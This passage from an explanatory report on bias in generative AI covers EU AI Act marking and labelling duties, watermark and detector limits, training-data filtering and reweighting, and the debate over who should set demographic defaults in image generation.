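### Marks, labels and filters

Labels can tell people that a picture is generated, but they don't remove its skew. In an experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, labels didn't detectably change how generated faces affected people's biases. Reliable labels may help more by letting researchers measure the share of exposure, one of the most uncertain numbers in the estimate.

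The AI Act now requires such marks. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and offer them in the EU, from deployers, who use them professionally.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marks on generated audio, images, video and text | Providers of newer systems | 2 August 2026 |
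| The same marks | Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Visible or audible labels on deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Labels on generated text about matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

The December date comes from the 2026 amendment, which gave older systems four extra months. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply, along with an optional EU icon. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) followed in July.

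Most of the media in this report's examples would carry a hidden mark but might have no visible label. Bedtime stories and most product descriptions need no label because they aren't about matters of public interest, and neither does text that a person has properly reviewed or an editor has taken control of. A picture counts as a deepfake only if it resembles something that exists or plausibly could, and people would wrongly take it for real. A lifelike picture of an invented doctor could qualify, depending on where it appears. People who post generated pictures privately don't have to label them. Standard editing is exempt from marking, and nothing made before 2 August 2026 needs a label. None of these duties limits how often a model depicts certain people or uses certain words.

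Marks can also be removed or go undetected. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that the visible mark on pictures from Google's Nano Banana Pro was easy to crop out. The pictures also contain a hidden mark called SynthID, but people who see them may have no tool to read it.

When generated items aren't marked, a platform that hides or demotes them has to rely on detectors, which also hide or demote some human work by mistake. The detector Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of bilingual ones. If 10% of human-written pages were bilingual and a search engine removed every page the detector flagged, bilingual pages would fall to 7.7% of the remaining human-written pages. The filter would reduce AI text but introduce a new bias against people who write in two languages. Demoting only marked items avoids this, but gives people a reason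 to remove the marks.

### Choosing what to train on

Filtering training data can unintentionally create or amplify demographic biases. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that this happened when the company removed sexual and violent pictures before training DALL·E 2. For example, if a collection has equal numbers of women and men, and a filter removes 20% of the pictures of women and 10% of those of men, women's share falls from 50% to 47%.

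A developer can compensate for the filter by counting each remaining picture of a woman 1.25 times and each remaining picture of a man 1.11 times. This restores the proportions but can't bring back kinds of pictures that the filter removed entirely. For its next model, OpenAI made the broad filters less strict and added narrower ones for the worst material. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says this reduced the bias against generating women. However, a broader collection raises the risk that unwanted material gets through.

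Extra weight can also protect rare material. In the earlier example, a thousand bedtime stories had a 37% chance of including none about a lighthouse keeper. Counting such stories three times in training reduces that chance to 5%, but the model will then write about lighthouse keepers three times as often as people do. The developer accepts this small skew to avoid losing the subject.

Castro and colleagues find that when everyone uses the AI, slightly over-representing unusual tastes can leave users better off on average than a perfectly accurate model would. Leaving unusual tastes out harms the people who have them and barely helps anyone else, because people with common tastes accept the default either way. The extra material also has to cover what is missing, since more stories about lighthouse keepers won't bring back stories about beekeepers. Castro and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob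 and colleagues in which adding rare data restored a model's performance only if it covered the part that had been lost.

Keeping old human data only slows a constant bias, so developers also need new human data, and they need to know where it came from. The EU's marks could help because the rules call for marks that work across companies' systems, which would let a developer recognise a competitor's output as well as its own. Older generated pages won't have marks, though, and people will have removed them from others. Licensing or commissioning new human work also costs money. Castro and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues suggesting a cheaper option, in which a program checks generated data and discards the bad items. The program doesn't have to be perfect, but one that treats unusual items as bad would remove the variety the developer needs.

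### Who should choose the target

There is little dispute about explicit requests. Raghavan says that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, OpenAI says it prioritizes stated preferences, and Popular AI argues for the same. The disagreement is about requests for just "a veterinarian", where the system has to fill in details the user left out.

Developers have mostly made that choice themselves, saying they want to serve everyone. OpenAI said in 2022 that it wanted images to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". Google gave a similar reason for Gemini, saying that its users come from all over the world. But the world's population is a poor baseline for images of a country's parliament or an eighteenth-century battle. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, observe that attempts to correct stereotypes have failed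 either by producing too little diversity or by adding it where it doesn't belong. They doubt whether changing prompts will be enough without better training data.

People who want users to decide see an unrequested detail as a fault in the tool. Popular AI calls diversity goals "a product defect" when they interfere with a picture's purpose, and the developer with the pizza picture asked whether ethnicity could simply stay unspecified. But a realistic picture of a child has to show some ethnicity, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Most users in the study by Richter and colleagues wanted proportions close to what they believed was real. That could be the default, but their beliefs were often wrong.

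The argument for involving regulators is that people who never chose to use a model still see its pictures. EU lawmakers call detecting and correcting bias "a substantial public interest" because it protects people from discrimination. So far they have made it easier to look for bias but have not set proportions for generated pictures. A legal target would bind every company, so models with opposite skews could no longer partly cancel each other out. A mistake in the target would also be harder to undo than Google's mistake.

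Others object to any deliberate adjustment. VentureBeat's *Google Gemini's wokeness sparks debate over AI censorship* describes critics in the technology industry who thought Gemini was pandering to diversity. Popular Science reports that the images drew attention from right-wing users who already objected to what they saw as heavy-handed diversity efforts in politics and business. On this view, a company that adjusts who appears in pictures is pushing its politics on the public. But a model without such adjustments still shows groups of people in some proportion, which depends on captions, filters and tuning that someone chose for other reasons. For example, OpenAI's filter unintentionally reduced the number of women.

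Leaving a skew alone is also a choice, though a less visible one. Developers could publish the mix of outputs they aim for with each kind of request, even if the policy is "whatever the training data produce". Users would then know what to expect when their prompts leave details out, and auditors would know what to test against.
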